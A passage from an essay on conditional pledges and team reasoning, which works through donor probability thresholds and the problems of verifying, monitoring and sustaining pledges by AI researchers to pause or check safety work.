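Donors who ignore tiny probabilities need team reasoning as well as assurance. Suppose a programme goes ahead only if 69,000 of 100,000 donors pledge $10,000 each, and that on the cautious figures it has about a 1 in 145,000 chance of preventing catastrophe, which is roughly Condorcet's threshold. Even if each of the other donors is 69 per cent likely to sign, independently, the chance that Shivani's signature decides whether the programme goes ahead is only about 1 in 370. Her signature therefore changes the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 50 million,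 which Condorcet would ignore. The pledge can assure her that enough others will contribute, but she must reason as part of the team to base her decision on the 1 in 145,000 chance they create together.

#### Promises about work

Conditional pledges are harder to write for researchers than for donors. Everyone can tell whether a donor has paid $10,000. But if a thousand researchers promised to "pace the frontier" once enough others had signed, one might stop training larger models while another only spent longer testing them, and both could claim to have done their part. Anthropic admits a similar difficulty in its policy, saying that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

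A pledge can avoid some of this by specifying an action and what triggers it. Researchers might promise to refuse work on any training run that outside evaluators haven't reviewed, once 500 colleagues have made the same promise. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which AI companies coordinate pauses based on evaluations for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts were agreeing about what companies should do and made no promise to act themselves.

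Even when a task is precise, other people may not be able to tell how well someone does it. Suppose Lena and researchers at nine other laboratories promise to spend one day a week checking one another's safety results. Each can see whether a report arrives, but not whether its writer spent a day looking for mistakes or skimmed the paper. If Lena suspects that the others are skimming, she has less reason to check carefully. The group could occasionally plant errors to see who finds them, though this would take time and might annoy people who were doing their best.

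People can also sign sincerely and drop out later. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead lasts only while it believes it has the lead, so it could lapse just when a competitor catches up and the promise becomes harder to keep. According to Giving What We Can's figures, even an individual's lifetime commitment may not last five years. Donors can guard against this by paying into an account that returns their money if the appeal fails, but researchers can't hand over years of work in advance.

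Suppose Henry and the other nine graduates all sign a conditional pledge to campaign, and each is 90 per cent likely to stay until the end. If the reform needs all ten, it has a 35 per cent chance of succeeding. If eight are enough, it has a 93 per cent chance. Recruiting two more equally reliable people would raise that chance above 99 per cent, but they would have to give up other work for a campaign that would probably succeed without them.
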